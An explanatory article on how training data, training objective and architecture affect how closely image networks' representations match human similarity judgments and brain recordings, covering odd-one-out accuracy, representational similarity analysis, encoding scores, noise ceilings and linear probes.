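# How training data, training objective and architecture affect the match between image networks and human vision

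## What is compared, and how a match with humans is measured

An image network is a program that takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new numbers. The numbers that a layer produces for a picture are called activations, and together they form the layer's *representation* of that picture. Researchers also have records of which of the same pictures people judge to be alike and what brain activity the pictures evoke. *Alignment* is the degree to which a network's representations match those records. Two networks may differ in alignment because of their architecture, the images they learned from, or the objective they were trained on.

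### What can differ between two networks

*Architecture* is how a network is wired, meaning which numbers in one layer feed into which numbers in the next, and through what operation. The two families that matter here are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over every position in the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three by three, so a filter for vertical edges responds to them anywhere in the picture. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, listed from oldest to newest. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and learns which patches to combine. Patches from opposite corners can influence each other in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network combines information from distant regions only gradually, over successive layers.

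A network's size is separate from its wiring. The same design can be made wider (more numbers per layer) or deeper (more layers), and researchers usually summarize both with the parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) used versions of one vision transformer design, Meta's DINOv3, ranging from 21 million to 7 billion parameters. Comparing those versions can test the effect of size, but not whether transformers differ from convolutional networks.

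*Training data* are the images, and any labels or captions, that a network learns from. The amount and kind of data can vary independently. The standard collection is ImageNet, whose usual version has somewhat more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Many networks now learn from collections hundreds or thousands of times larger. Raugel and colleagues varied only the kind of image by assembling three sets of 10 million images each: ordinary photographs, satellite pictures, and microscope pictures of cells.

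The *training objective* is the quantity that training optimises. When images are labelled, the network outputs a probability for every category, and training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one. For a picture of a cat, this value is 0.69 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. Training without labels is called self-supervised learning. SimCLR and MoCo make two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it differently and shifting its colours. Training then makes the network's representations of the two copies more similar to each other and less similar to those of other images. Older self-supervised methods train the network to solve puzzles, such as working out how far a picture has been turned. Image-text training, the method behind CLIP, uses one network to turn each image into a list of numbers and a second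 to do the same for each caption. Training makes an image's list similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions.

Training objective and training data cannot be completely separated, since training on captions requires a dataset that has them. Some experiments separate the two better than others. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) kept ImageNet's photographs but replaced the 1,000 categories with as few as two broad ones, so the network had to learn different distinctions from the same images.

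The *training recipe* is everything else about a training run, such as how strongly the images are altered during training, the learning rate (how big a step each adjustment takes) and the number of passes through the data. The recipe is easy to overlook, and it is hard to hold fixed because settings that suit one architecture can work badly for another. Mehta and Bonner trained their ResNet-50 with a learning rate of 0.015 and their vision transformer with one of 0.0003, using different optimisation algorithms. They measured both after 20 passes through the images, which completed the planned schedule for the ResNet-50 but less than a quarter of the schedule for the transformer. These differences don't undermine their own comparison, which is between numbers of categories within one architecture. But any difference between their ResNet-50 and their transformer could come from the recipe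 as well as the architecture.

### The human and animal data

Much of the behavioural evidence comes from THINGS, a database of 1,854 nameable objects and 26,107 photographs of them. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released 4.70 million similarity judgments that 12,340 people had made online about these objects. For each judgment, a person saw photographs of three different objects (a triplet) and picked the one least like the other two.

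The triplet task has two advantages over asking people to rate similarity on a scale. People don't have to give a number, so it doesn't matter if one person's "five out of seven" is another's "three". The third picture also provides a context, which affects what counts as similar. A cat and a dog belong together when the third picture is a candelabra, but perhaps not when it is a lion. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner et al., 2025) therefore defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people keep them together across many different third images.

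The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the judgments cover fewer than one in two hundred. Hebart and colleagues therefore used the judgments to fit 66 numbers to each object, most of them easy to interpret (how animal-like it is, how colourful). They can estimate the similarity of any pair from these numbers. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) scores networks directly on an earlier batch of 1.46 million judgments from 5,301 people, while Mehta and Bonner compare networks with the 66 fitted numbers. Both are tests on "THINGS behaviour", but their scores are not interchangeable.

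The main source of data on human brain activity is the Natural Scenes Dataset. It contains functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, which track blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues (2022), in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, scanned eight people in 30 to 40 sessions each over a year. Each participant saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes, up to three times apiece, and reported each time whether the picture had appeared before, a task that kept them attentive. The plan was to show 1,000 pictures to all eight people and a different 9,000 to each person, for a total of 73,000. Four of the eight did not complete all 40 sessions, so the dataset holds responses to 70,566 different pictures.

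Allen and colleagues chose the dataset's eight participants from 14 candidates for the quality of their data, so the signal is cleaner than a random sample of people would give. The photographs come from COCO, a computer-vision collection. Hebart and colleagues point out that 80 categories, including giraffes and toilets, dominate COCO. THINGS covers the range of everyday objects more evenly but shows them one at a time.

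fMRI is slow and blurred, and electrodes are neither. Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax*, recorded from macaque monkeys that looked at THINGS photographs. Their THINGS Ventral-stream Spiking Dataset, or TVSD, covers three stations of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition: V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, V4 midway, and the inferotemporal cortex at the far end. Each recording site picks up the pooled firing of several neurons. The released recordings that Mehta and Bonner analysed come from two monkeys and contain 22,248 images shown once and 100 images shown 30 times. The single showings give breadth, and the repeated ones make it possible to work out how reliable each electrode is. A match with TVSD is of course a match with monkeys, and it bears on human vision only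 as far as the two species see alike.

### Odd-one-out accuracy

The most direct measure puts the network through the same triplet task as the people. Muttenthaler and colleagues feed the three photographs to the network, take the representation of each from a chosen layer, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair:

$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

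Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two lists of activations, each treated as an arrow in space. The numerator is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Dividing it by the lengths of both arrows makes the result depend only on their directions. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Take a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and suppose the similarities come out as follows:

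- cat and dog: 0.80
- cat and candelabra: 0.25
- dog and candelabra: 0.20

The cat and the dog are the closest pair, so the candelabra is the network's odd one out. If the person who saw this triplet also picked the candelabra, it counts as a hit. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets that are hits, and guessing would give one third. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so the answer would have been the same if the cat and the dog had scored 0.26 instead of 0.80.

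The percentage depends on which layer is used, how similarity is calculated, and whether anything is fitted to human choices first. For networks that learned ImageNet labels, Muttenthaler and colleagues try both the final category scores and the layer just before them and keep the better result. For CLIP and its relatives, they use the layer that training matched with captions. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), a later paper from Muttenthaler and other colleagues, uses only the numerator of the similarity formula, without dividing by length, so long arrows count for more. The procedure above uses the trained network unchanged, but some studies first fit a linear map from its activations to human choices, called a linear probe.

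### Representational similarity analysis

Brain recordings contain no odd-one-out choices. They are also hard to compare directly with a network's activations, because a layer may have 4,096 activations and a brain region 3,000 voxels, and no activation corresponds to any particular voxel. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by making a table for each system of how similar its responses to different images are, then comparing the tables. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) stress in *Representational geometry* that once the tables cover the same images, a plain correlation between them is enough, whatever the systems consist of.

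Adding a picture of a table (the furniture) to the three pictures above gives four images and therefore six pairs. The network's similarities below include the three values from the triplet and three new ones. The human values could come from ratings or from patterns of brain activity. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Pair | Network similarity | Network rank | Human similarity | Human rank |
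|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| candelabra, table | 0.45 | 2 | 0.60 | 2 |
| dog, table | 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 | 4 |
| cat, candelabra | 0.25 | 4 | 0.10 | 5 |
| dog, candelabra | 0.20 | 5 | 0.05 | 6 |
| cat, table | 0.15 | 6 | 0.25 | 3 |

The usual way to correlate the two columns is Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the pairs. With $d$ for the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ for the number of pairs,

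$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0+0+1+1+1+9)}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.66$$

The two systems share the same main structure, with animals grouped together and household objects grouped together, and most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from one pair, the cat and the table. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing ranks because there is seldom reason to think that a given change in a model's similarity corresponds to an equal change in a brain scanner's readings, so only the order can fairly be expected to match.

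Real studies differ from the example mainly in scale. Each entry is normally the Pearson correlation between two activation lists, which is their cosine after subtracting each list's average. Many authors, including Mehta and Bonner, record dissimilarity instead, which is one minus that correlation. This reverses the rankings in both columns and leaves $\rho$ unchanged. Mehta and Bonner's behavioural test uses 1,484 objects, which make about 1.1 million pairs. They also choose the layer on one set of objects and report its score on another, because the layer that scores best on a single set does so partly by luck.

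RSA involves no fitting at all. Every activation counts as it stands, and so does every voxel.

### Encoding score

The encoding score does involve fitting. It is a measure of how well the network's activations *predict* brain responses once the researcher is free to decide how much weight each activation deserves. Let $X$ be a table with one row per image and one column per activation, and $Y$ a table with one row per image and one column per voxel. Raugel and colleagues look for the table of weights $W$ that minimises

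$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions $XW$. The second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength is set by $\lambda$. Fitting with this penalty is called ridge regression. Without it, a layer with thousands of activations could reproduce the responses to a few thousand images almost perfectly by fitting their noise, and would then fail on new images. Raugel and colleagues try ten values of $\lambda$ between 1 and 100 million and use the data to select one.

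The match is measured on images that were not used in the fit. The researcher predicts each voxel's responses to these held-out images and correlates the predictions with the measured responses. If the predictions for four new images are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and the scanner recorded 1.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.0, the correlation is 0.87. Real voxels are far noisier than this example. Raugel and colleagues divide the images into five parts, hold out each part in turn and average the results, then average again over voxels. This last average depends on which voxels are included, so the selection is worth checking in any study. Raugel and colleagues include regions as far from the visual areas as the prefrontal cortex, while Mehta and Bonner, in their encoding analysis, use only reliable voxels in visual cortex. Including such distant regions will lower the average for the same network.

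The encoding score and RSA can disagree about the same network. In a layer with 1,000 activations, for example, ten might respond to animals and the rest to textures and colours. A voxel that responds to animals is easy to predict from this layer, because the regression can put large weights on those ten activations and small ones on the rest, so the encoding score is high. In the similarity table, the other 990 outweigh the ten, so a cat and a dog may not even have similar activations overall, and the RSA score is low. The encoding score thus depends on whether a weighted sum can extract the information, while RSA depends on whether the information is as prominent in the network as in the brain. Which score better measures alignment depends partly on the question being asked.

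### The noise ceiling

No model can be expected to reach the nominal maximum on any of these measures, because people disagree with one another and brain recordings are noisy. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach on a given set of data.

For triplets, disagreement between people limits how well a model can score. If 24 out of 25 people call the candelabra odd next to a cat and a dog, a perfect model gives that answer and is right 96% of the time. For a knife, a table and a candelabra, the votes might split ten, eight and seven, and then no single answer is right more than 40% of the time. To estimate the ceiling for the first batch of THINGS judgments, the researchers collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets and got 67.22%. Hebart and colleagues give estimates between 67.67% and 68.91% for the old and new batches, each uncertain by about a percentage point.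 A network that scored 50% would therefore have covered about half the distance from chance, which is one in three, to the ceiling.

Differences between people explain much of the gap between 67% and 100%, more than carelessness does. When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same triplet twice, the consistency of the answers implied a ceiling of about 86%, though the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some participants may have remembered their answer. The limit is 67% for a model that gives everybody the same answer, as all the networks here do.

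For a voxel, Allen and colleagues split the variation in its responses into a part that depends on the picture (signal) and a part that changes from one showing of the same picture to the next (noise). Averaging over $n$ showings shrinks the noise, so the share of variance that a model could explain is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n}$$

If a voxel's noise variance is four times its signal variance, a model can explain at most 20% of the variance in responses to single showings and 43% in the average of three. In the participants' visual cortex, this ceiling is typically 36% with three showings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.60. An encoding score of 0.30, measured as a correlation, is half the maximum for such a voxel.

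In RSA, the ceiling is a range. To get the upper bound, Nili and colleagues average the similarity tables of all participants and correlate the average with each person's own table. This bound is slightly too high because each person contributed to the average. To get the lower bound, which is slightly too low, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone else's. A model that scores between the two bounds has explained all that the data allow.

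Only some authors divide their scores by the ceiling. Mehta and Bonner do not divide their encoding scores, but they first discard voxels and electrodes that respond too erratically, which raises the ceiling of those that remain. So if one laboratory reports a correlation of 0.4 and another reports 0.5, the second network is not necessarily the better match.

### Surveys and controlled comparisons

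Researchers can investigate what causes a closer match through surveys or controlled comparisons. In a survey, they score finished networks that others have trained and look for what the high scorers have in common. This requires no new training and can cover many networks, but the factors vary together, as Raugel and colleagues object. Suppose a CLIP vision transformer scores higher than a ResNet-50 that learned ImageNet's labels. The two differ in architecture, in the number and kind of images, in whether they learned from captions or labels, and in training recipe, so the scores alone can't show which difference was responsible. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing networks that match in most respects, as Muttenthaler and colleagues do with a group of ResNet-50s trained under different objectives. In a controlled comparison, researchers train the networks themselves and change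 one factor while holding the others fixed. Raugel and colleagues trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer on each of three sets of 10 million images, for the same number of steps, so a difference in score has to come from the kind of image or from the random starting weights. (Mehta and Bonner train their main networks three times to gauge the effect of those weights.) However, an effect measured in one transformer with one objective may be larger, smaller or absent in a network of another design.

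## Pretrained networks tested against human similarity judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues (ICLR 2023) compared 78 pretrained networks and found that a network's size and architecture have "essentially no effect" on how well its representations match human similarity judgments. The training data and the training objective each had a much larger effect. Most of the earlier comparisons they list covered two to twelve networks, too few to separate one factor from another. With 78, they could pick out groups of networks that differ mainly in one respect, and they based their finding on those groups.

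### The networks and the judgments

Of the 78 networks, 53 learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories from labels. Seven ResNet-50s learned from ImageNet's photographs without labels. Four vision transformers learned from ImageNet-21K, the full collection of about 14 million photographs in some 21,000 categories. Ten networks (eight versions of CLIP, and Google's ALIGN and BASIC) learned to match images with captions, and three learned from EcoSet, another collection of labelled photographs. The last, ViT-G/14, is a very large vision transformer that learned the labels of JFT-3B, a private Google collection of about three billion images in roughly 30,000 categories.

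Muttenthaler and colleagues tested all the networks on the triplet task, using the 1.46 million THINGS judgments. They also used two smaller datasets from a multi-arrangement task, in which a person arranges pictures on a computer screen so that more similar pictures are closer together. In one, 20 people arranged 118 photographs from ImageNet, and in the other, 20 people arranged 144 photographs, three for each of 48 kinds of object. Because the distances give a table of similarities, the researchers used RSA to compare the networks with people on these two datasets.

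Networks that classify images better did not match people better. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly and BASIC 89.5%, yet they agree with people on 50.5% and 50.7% of triplets.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether triplets are a poor measure of what a classifier knows. They built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures, taking two pictures from one broad class and the third from another. Accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy, so good classifiers can do the task when the categories determine the answer. Human choices on THINGS depend on something that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reflect.

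### Changing the objective

The first group consists of ResNet-50s trained on the same ImageNet photographs with different objectives. Most come from *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which compared nine objectives and tuned the settings for each. All nine train networks on the same 1,000 labels. The standard objective is softmax cross-entropy, described earlier, and the others modify or replace it. Muttenthaler and colleagues report the following odd-one-out accuracies for six of the nine.

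| Objective | How it differs from the standard one | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine softmax | Scores depend on the direction of the activation list, not its length | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| Extra weight penalty | Discourages large weights in the final layer | 77.8% | 52.6% |
| Softmax (standard) | | 76.9% | 50.9% |
| Label smoothing | Reserves a little of the target probability for all categories equally | 77.6% | 45.8% |
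| Sigmoid | Treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question | 78.2% | 44.7% |
| Squared error | Pushes the correct score to a fixed value and the rest to zero | 77.1% | 41.0% |

These networks' ImageNet accuracies are within 1.3 points of each other, but their odd-one-out accuracies span 11.8 points, a third of the distance between chance and the noise ceiling. This spread comes from a seemingly minor difference in how the networks learn their labels.

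Seven more ResNet-50s learned from ImageNet's photographs without labels. The two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo, contrast altered copies of one image with other images, and they scored 47.3% and 47.9%. Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg also use altered copies but don't contrast them with other images, and all three scored about 42%. Jigsaw, which puts shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet, which predicts how far an image has been turned, scored lowest, at just under 40%. SimCLR and MoCo classify ImageNet images less accurately than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, so classification ability can't explain the contrastive networks' higher scores.

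Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that contrasting an image with other images improves alignment. This is plausible because telling images apart by how much they differ is close to what the triplet task requires, but the evidence is a comparison of only two contrastive networks with three others. Differences in training recipe may also have contributed, since the two contrastive networks came from one software library and the other three from their developers' own releases.

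### Changing the architecture and the size

To test architecture, the comparison uses 16 networks from an earlier study by Kornblith and two colleagues. They belong to five design families (DenseNet, Inception, MobileNet, NASNet and ResNet), and all learned ImageNet's labels with the standard softmax objective under similar settings. Their ImageNet accuracies range from 71.7% to 80.8%, but Muttenthaler and colleagues report odd-one-out accuracies of only 50.4% to 51.7%. The three best classifiers are among the four networks that best match human judgments, so better architectures may help slightly, by about one percentage point at most.

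However, all 16 are convolutional networks, so they are not evidence that convolutional networks and transformers match people equally well. The six vision transformers that learned the same ImageNet labels scored between 37.0% and 42.5%, well below all 16. This gap does not show that architecture is the cause, because the transformers came from other laboratories with other training recipes, and four of the six used the sigmoid objective, which also lowers the score of a ResNet-50.

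The versions of CLIP are a better test of that because all eight learned from the same captioned images with the same objective. Five are built on ResNets and three on vision transformers. The ResNets scored between 47.6% and 52.8% and the transformers between 46.7% and 51.4%. These ranges largely overlap, so there is little sign that the choice between the two families matters under image-text training.

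Training settings can matter more than architecture. The 78 networks include two ResNet-152s, both trained on ImageNet's labels with softmax. One scored 51.0%, and the other scored 46.6% and was three points better at classification. This 4.4-point gap is more than three times the spread across the 16 architectures, and it presumably comes from settings such as the learning rate and image augmentation. Someone comparing a DenseNet from one source with a ResNet from another could easily mistake such an effect for an effect of architecture.

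Parameter count had no consistent relation to odd-one-out accuracy. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers from the same source scored 51.0%, 50.9% and 51.0%. In the EfficientNet family, accuracy fell from 45.4% for the smallest of the eight networks to 38.5% for the fifth smallest, but was 45.8% for the largest. All these networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A larger network may need more images before its size can make a difference, and later experiments tested this by varying both network size and the number of images.

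The two arrangement datasets gave the same overall result, even though the task, participants, pictures and measure were all different. Alignment varied with the objective and the training data, but not with architecture or size. This finding doesn't extend to every kind of similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that in other researchers' studies of how close a distorted picture looks to its original, the middle layers of small architectures match people's judgments best.

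### Why the best layer depends on the objective

The best layer to test depends on the training objective. In networks trained with standard softmax, the final category scores consistently gave higher odd-one-out accuracy than the penultimate layer. Under the other objectives, the penultimate layer was often better. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore keep the better of the two results.

This dependence is less surprising given that the objective mainly affects a network's later layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared corresponding layers of ResNet-50s trained with different objectives and found them very similar through the first two thirds of the network, with consistent differences only in the last third. Odd-one-out accuracy is normally highest in the top layers, so it is measured where the choice of objective makes a difference.

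How a training objective treats wrong categories probably explains much of how well the network's scores match human similarity judgments. When a network learns from a picture of a cat, the standard objective rewards it for scoring "cat" above everything else, but lets the scores for "lynx" and "dog" stay well above the score for "table lamp". The scores then contain a good deal of information about what a cat is like. Squared error pushes all the wrong scores towards the same value. Label smoothing, according to earlier work that Kornblith and colleagues cite, encourages the categories to sit at equal distances. If a cat, a dog and a lamp were all equally far apart, the network would have no basis for picking the odd one out.

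That can't be the full explanation. Kornblith and colleagues found that every objective that beat standard softmax on ImageNet also separated the categories more sharply in the penultimate layer. Cosine softmax is one of these objectives, and it has the highest odd-one-out accuracy of the group.

The advantage of the category scores is also limited to matching similarity judgments. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained new classifiers on the two layers for 12 other image collections, the penultimate layer did better almost every time. A layer can contain more information and still match people's similarity judgments less well, as with the encoding score and RSA, and the linear probe addresses this problem.

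### The linear probe

A linear probe changes how much each activation counts and how activations combine, and leaves the network itself untouched. To fit one, Muttenthaler and colleagues first turn similarities into probabilities. For a triplet of images $i$, $j$ and $k$, with $S_{a,b}$ for the similarity of two of them, the probability that $a$ and $b$ are the most similar pair is

$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{\exp(S_{a,b})}{\exp(S_{i,j}) + \exp(S_{i,k}) + \exp(S_{j,k})}$$

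In the earlier example, the similarity was 0.80 for the cat and the dog, 0.25 for the cat and the candelabra, and 0.20 for the dog and the candelabra. The probability of the cat-dog pair is then

$$\frac{e^{0.80}}{e^{0.80} + e^{0.25} + e^{0.20}} = \frac{2.23}{2.23 + 1.28 + 1.22} \approx 0.47$$

So the candelabra is the odd one out with a probability of 0.47. This is the most likely answer, but only a hesitant one.

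The probe itself is a square table of weights $W$ that multiplies every activation list before the comparison. The similarity of two images becomes $S_{i,j} = (Wx_i)^\top (Wx_j)$, which is the numerator of the cosine formula applied to the transformed lists. Fitting looks for the $W$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log p(\{a_s, b_s\}) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $\{a_s, b_s\}$ is the pair that a person kept together in triplet $s$, and $n$ is the number of triplets. The first term is small when the formula gives high probabilities to the pairs that people chose. The second penalises large weights, as in ridge regression.

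If a person picks the candelabra, that choice adds $-\log 0.47 \approx 0.75$ to the sum. If $W$ doubled every activation, the three similarities would quadruple to 3.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the probability would rise to 0.83, and the contribution would fall to 0.18. The odd one out would be the same, so odd-one-out accuracy would not change. Accuracy improves only when $W$ changes which pair is closest. Suppose a network represents a lemon as more similar to a tennis ball than to a banana, because it gives most weight to shape. A probe that strengthens the activations related to food and weakens those related to roundness can make the lemon more similar to the banana.

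The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations, so $W$ has about 4.2 million entries and the probe could overfit. To guard against this, Muttenthaler and colleagues divide the objects into three parts. They fit the probe on triplets whose objects all come from two of the parts and test it on triplets from the third. They discard triplets that mix fitting and test objects, which leaves about 433,000 for fitting and 54,000 for testing. The probe can't score well by memorising where people place a particular object, because none of the test objects were used to fit it.

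Probing raised the scores of almost all the networks, often by five to ten points. A $W$ learned from THINGS triplets also substantially increased the RSA correlations on both arrangement datasets, which were not used to fit it. The probes had evidently captured something about how people see similarity in general, beyond what was specific to one online task. After probing, the penultimate layer was nearly always better than the category scores, whatever the training objective.

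The table below compares the main groups using scores from Muttenthaler and colleagues. "Raw" scores are measured without a probe, and "probed" scores with a probe on the layer before the category scores, or its equivalent.

| Group | Networks | Raw | Probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, label-based objectives | 10 | 41.0–52.8% | 49.9–56.7% |
| Convolutional architectures, softmax | 16 | 50.4–51.7% | 55.0–56.1% |
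| ResNet-50, contrastive | 2 | 47.3–47.9% | 55.9–56.4% |
| ResNet-50, altered copies without contrast | 3 | 42.3–42.4% | 50.5–51.8% |
| ResNet-50, puzzles | 2 | 39.6–39.8% | 50.1–50.8% |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet labels | 6 | 37.0–42.5% | 47.0–51.4% |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet-21K labels | 4 | 41.0–46.2% | 51.3–56.8% |
| EcoSet labels | 3 | 47.0–52.0% | 50.6–53.6% |
| Image-text training | 10 | 43.6–52.8% | 59.9–61.2% |
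| ViT-G/14, JFT-3B labels | 1 | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The first row includes MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels and so changes both the data and the objective.

### How far the best networks are from people

The noise ceiling shows how well any model could do, but not whether a reasonably simple model could do that well. To find out, Muttenthaler and colleagues compare the networks with a model built from the human choices themselves. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings, which does not process images. It gives each of the 1,854 objects a list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero, and adjusts the lists until the softmax formula above predicts people's choices. It also estimates how certain each number is and drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a value reliably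 above zero. On THINGS, about 44 dimensions remain, and many are easy to name because they correspond to categories or to an object's function, structure or colour.

VICE predicts 63.8% of human choices, usually rounded to 64%. All the results then fit on one scale.

| | Odd-one-out accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% | 0% |
| Best raw network (ViT-G/14) | 53.9% | 61% |
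| Best probed network trained on standard ImageNet | 56.7% | 69% |
| Probed image-text networks and ViT-G/14 | 60–61.5% | 79–83% |
| VICE | 64% | 90% |
| Noise ceiling | 67.2% | 100% |

The best networks come within about three points of VICE, and the comparison somewhat favors VICE. VICE was trained on human choices about every object on which it is tested, whereas the probed networks are tested on objects that weren't used to train their probes. VICE can't make predictions about objects absent from its training triplets. The difference in procedure may account for some of the gap.

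Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap with human judgments. The image-text networks were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet their scores after linear probing differ by little more than a point. The researchers suggest that training may need additional forms of supervision, and human judgments are an obvious candidate. They tested only linear transformations of the networks' representations, so existing networks might match human judgments more closely under a more flexible transformation.

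### Which concepts networks match

An average over all triplets can hide large differences between kinds of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore sorted triplets by the VICE dimension that best explains why two of the objects belong together. A triplet with a cat and a dog, for instance, would probably go to an animal dimension. They used only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so that a perfect score is 100%.

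Before probing, no kind of network was best on every dimension. On one of the animal dimensions, image-text networks did well and networks trained on ImageNet did worst. On vehicles, ResNets trained with cosine softmax were best, while image-text networks were among the worst. The best ImageNet network beat ViT-G/14 on tools, technology, paper and liquids, although ViT-G/14 was trained on vastly more images.

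After probing, ViT-G/14 and the image-text networks did better than the other networks on almost every concept, with outdoor objects and powdery substances among the few exceptions. Their lead was largest for sports equipment and for objects associated with royalty. A crown and a throne belong together because of how people use them. Captions or labels from 30,000 categories might convey more about such uses than ImageNet's labels do, an explanation that the result fits but does not test.

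The researchers also used ridge regression to predict each VICE dimension from a network's activations. In most networks, the predictions explained more than 70% of the variance in the dimensions that matter most to people's choices. The food and animal dimensions were easy to predict, while less important ones, such as sports and royal objects, were harder. So the overall agreement between networks and people comes disproportionately from a few broad distinctions that both make.

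Networks also differ in which kinds of triplets they get wrong. On triplets where VICE indicates that nearly everyone would agree, networks trained on ImageNet still chose differently from people 10% to 30% of the time, even though the images were ordinary photographs of ordinary objects. CLIP, BASIC and ViT-G/14 had close to zero error on these triplets, even without a probe, so their raw scores of around 50% must be mainly due to errors on triplets where people are less certain.

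### Data, captions or size

According to the survey's abstract, both the training data and the objective contribute to the match with human judgments. The results make their effects hard to separate, because the networks with the highest probed scores differ from the rest in the number and kind of training images, and often in objective and size as well.

In the survey, ViT-G/14 learned from labels and has a probed score of 61.2%, the same as the best image-text network, so captions aren't necessary for a high score. A very large network isn't necessary either, since the smallest CLIP network, built on a ResNet-50, reaches 59.9%, far above any ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. All eleven of the top networks were trained on very large and varied sets of images. This makes data the most likely explanation for their scores, though the survey has no network trained on CLIP's images without their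 captions, and its larger image sets are always more varied too.

The vision transformers come closer to a controlled comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues include four designs from one source, each in one version trained on ImageNet and another trained on ImageNet-21K, all with the sigmoid objective. Training on the larger dataset, ImageNet-21K, raised the raw scores of all four designs by 4.0 to 7.3 points. It raised the probed scores of three by 6.0 to 9.8 points and left that of the largest unchanged. This suggests that training data affects the scores, but ImageNet-21K has more photographs as well as more and finer categories, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

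Three networks trained on EcoSet, an image collection designed to bring networks closer to human perception, scored lower than networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. A sensible change to the training images may therefore not help. For AlexNet and VGG-16, the difference was half a point or less before probing and about two and a half points after. The difference was larger for ResNet-50, but its size depends on which ImageNet-trained version is used for comparison, so the training recipe is again a possible cause.

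A bigger difficulty is that the evidence for an effect of training data comes from a different measure than the evidence for an effect of the objective. Networks trained on large datasets have no clear advantage on raw scores. ViT-G/14 scores highest of all 78 networks, but ALIGN scores 43.6%, lower than AlexNet, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency. After probing, the large-data networks have a clear advantage. All eleven score at least 59.9%, and no other network scores above 56.8%.

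The opposite holds for the training objective. Scores for the ten ResNet-50s with label-based objectives span 11.8 points on the raw measure and 6.9 points after probing. Most of the remaining spread comes from squared error, without which the probed range is 2.5 points. Label smoothing scores 5.1 points lower than standard softmax on the raw measure, but only half a point lower after probing. Networks trained with most of these objectives apparently contained the information that people use, but the raw similarities didn't reflect it well. But among the self-supervised networks, the contrastive methods kept a lead of at least four points over the others after probing, so the objective can affect more than how features are weighted.

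The probe even reverses the effect of size on how well CLIP's five ResNets match human judgments. With each step up in size, the raw score falls, from 52.8% for the smallest network to 47.6% for the largest, while the probed score rises, from 59.9% to 61.1%.

Only the result for convolutional architectures looks the same on both measures, with a spread of 1.3 points before probing and 1.1 after. But a small spread after probing is weak evidence by itself, because fitting different networks to the same human choices makes them more alike. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) measures this effect directly on the THINGS images. The similarity tables of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting, and the correlations were uniformly high after each network had its own linear transformation fitted to odd-one-out choices. The transformation can also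 discard distinctions the network had made. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that a plain probe of this kind does not preserve a representation's local structure, meaning which images are each other's closest neighbours.

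## Pretrained networks tested against brain recordings

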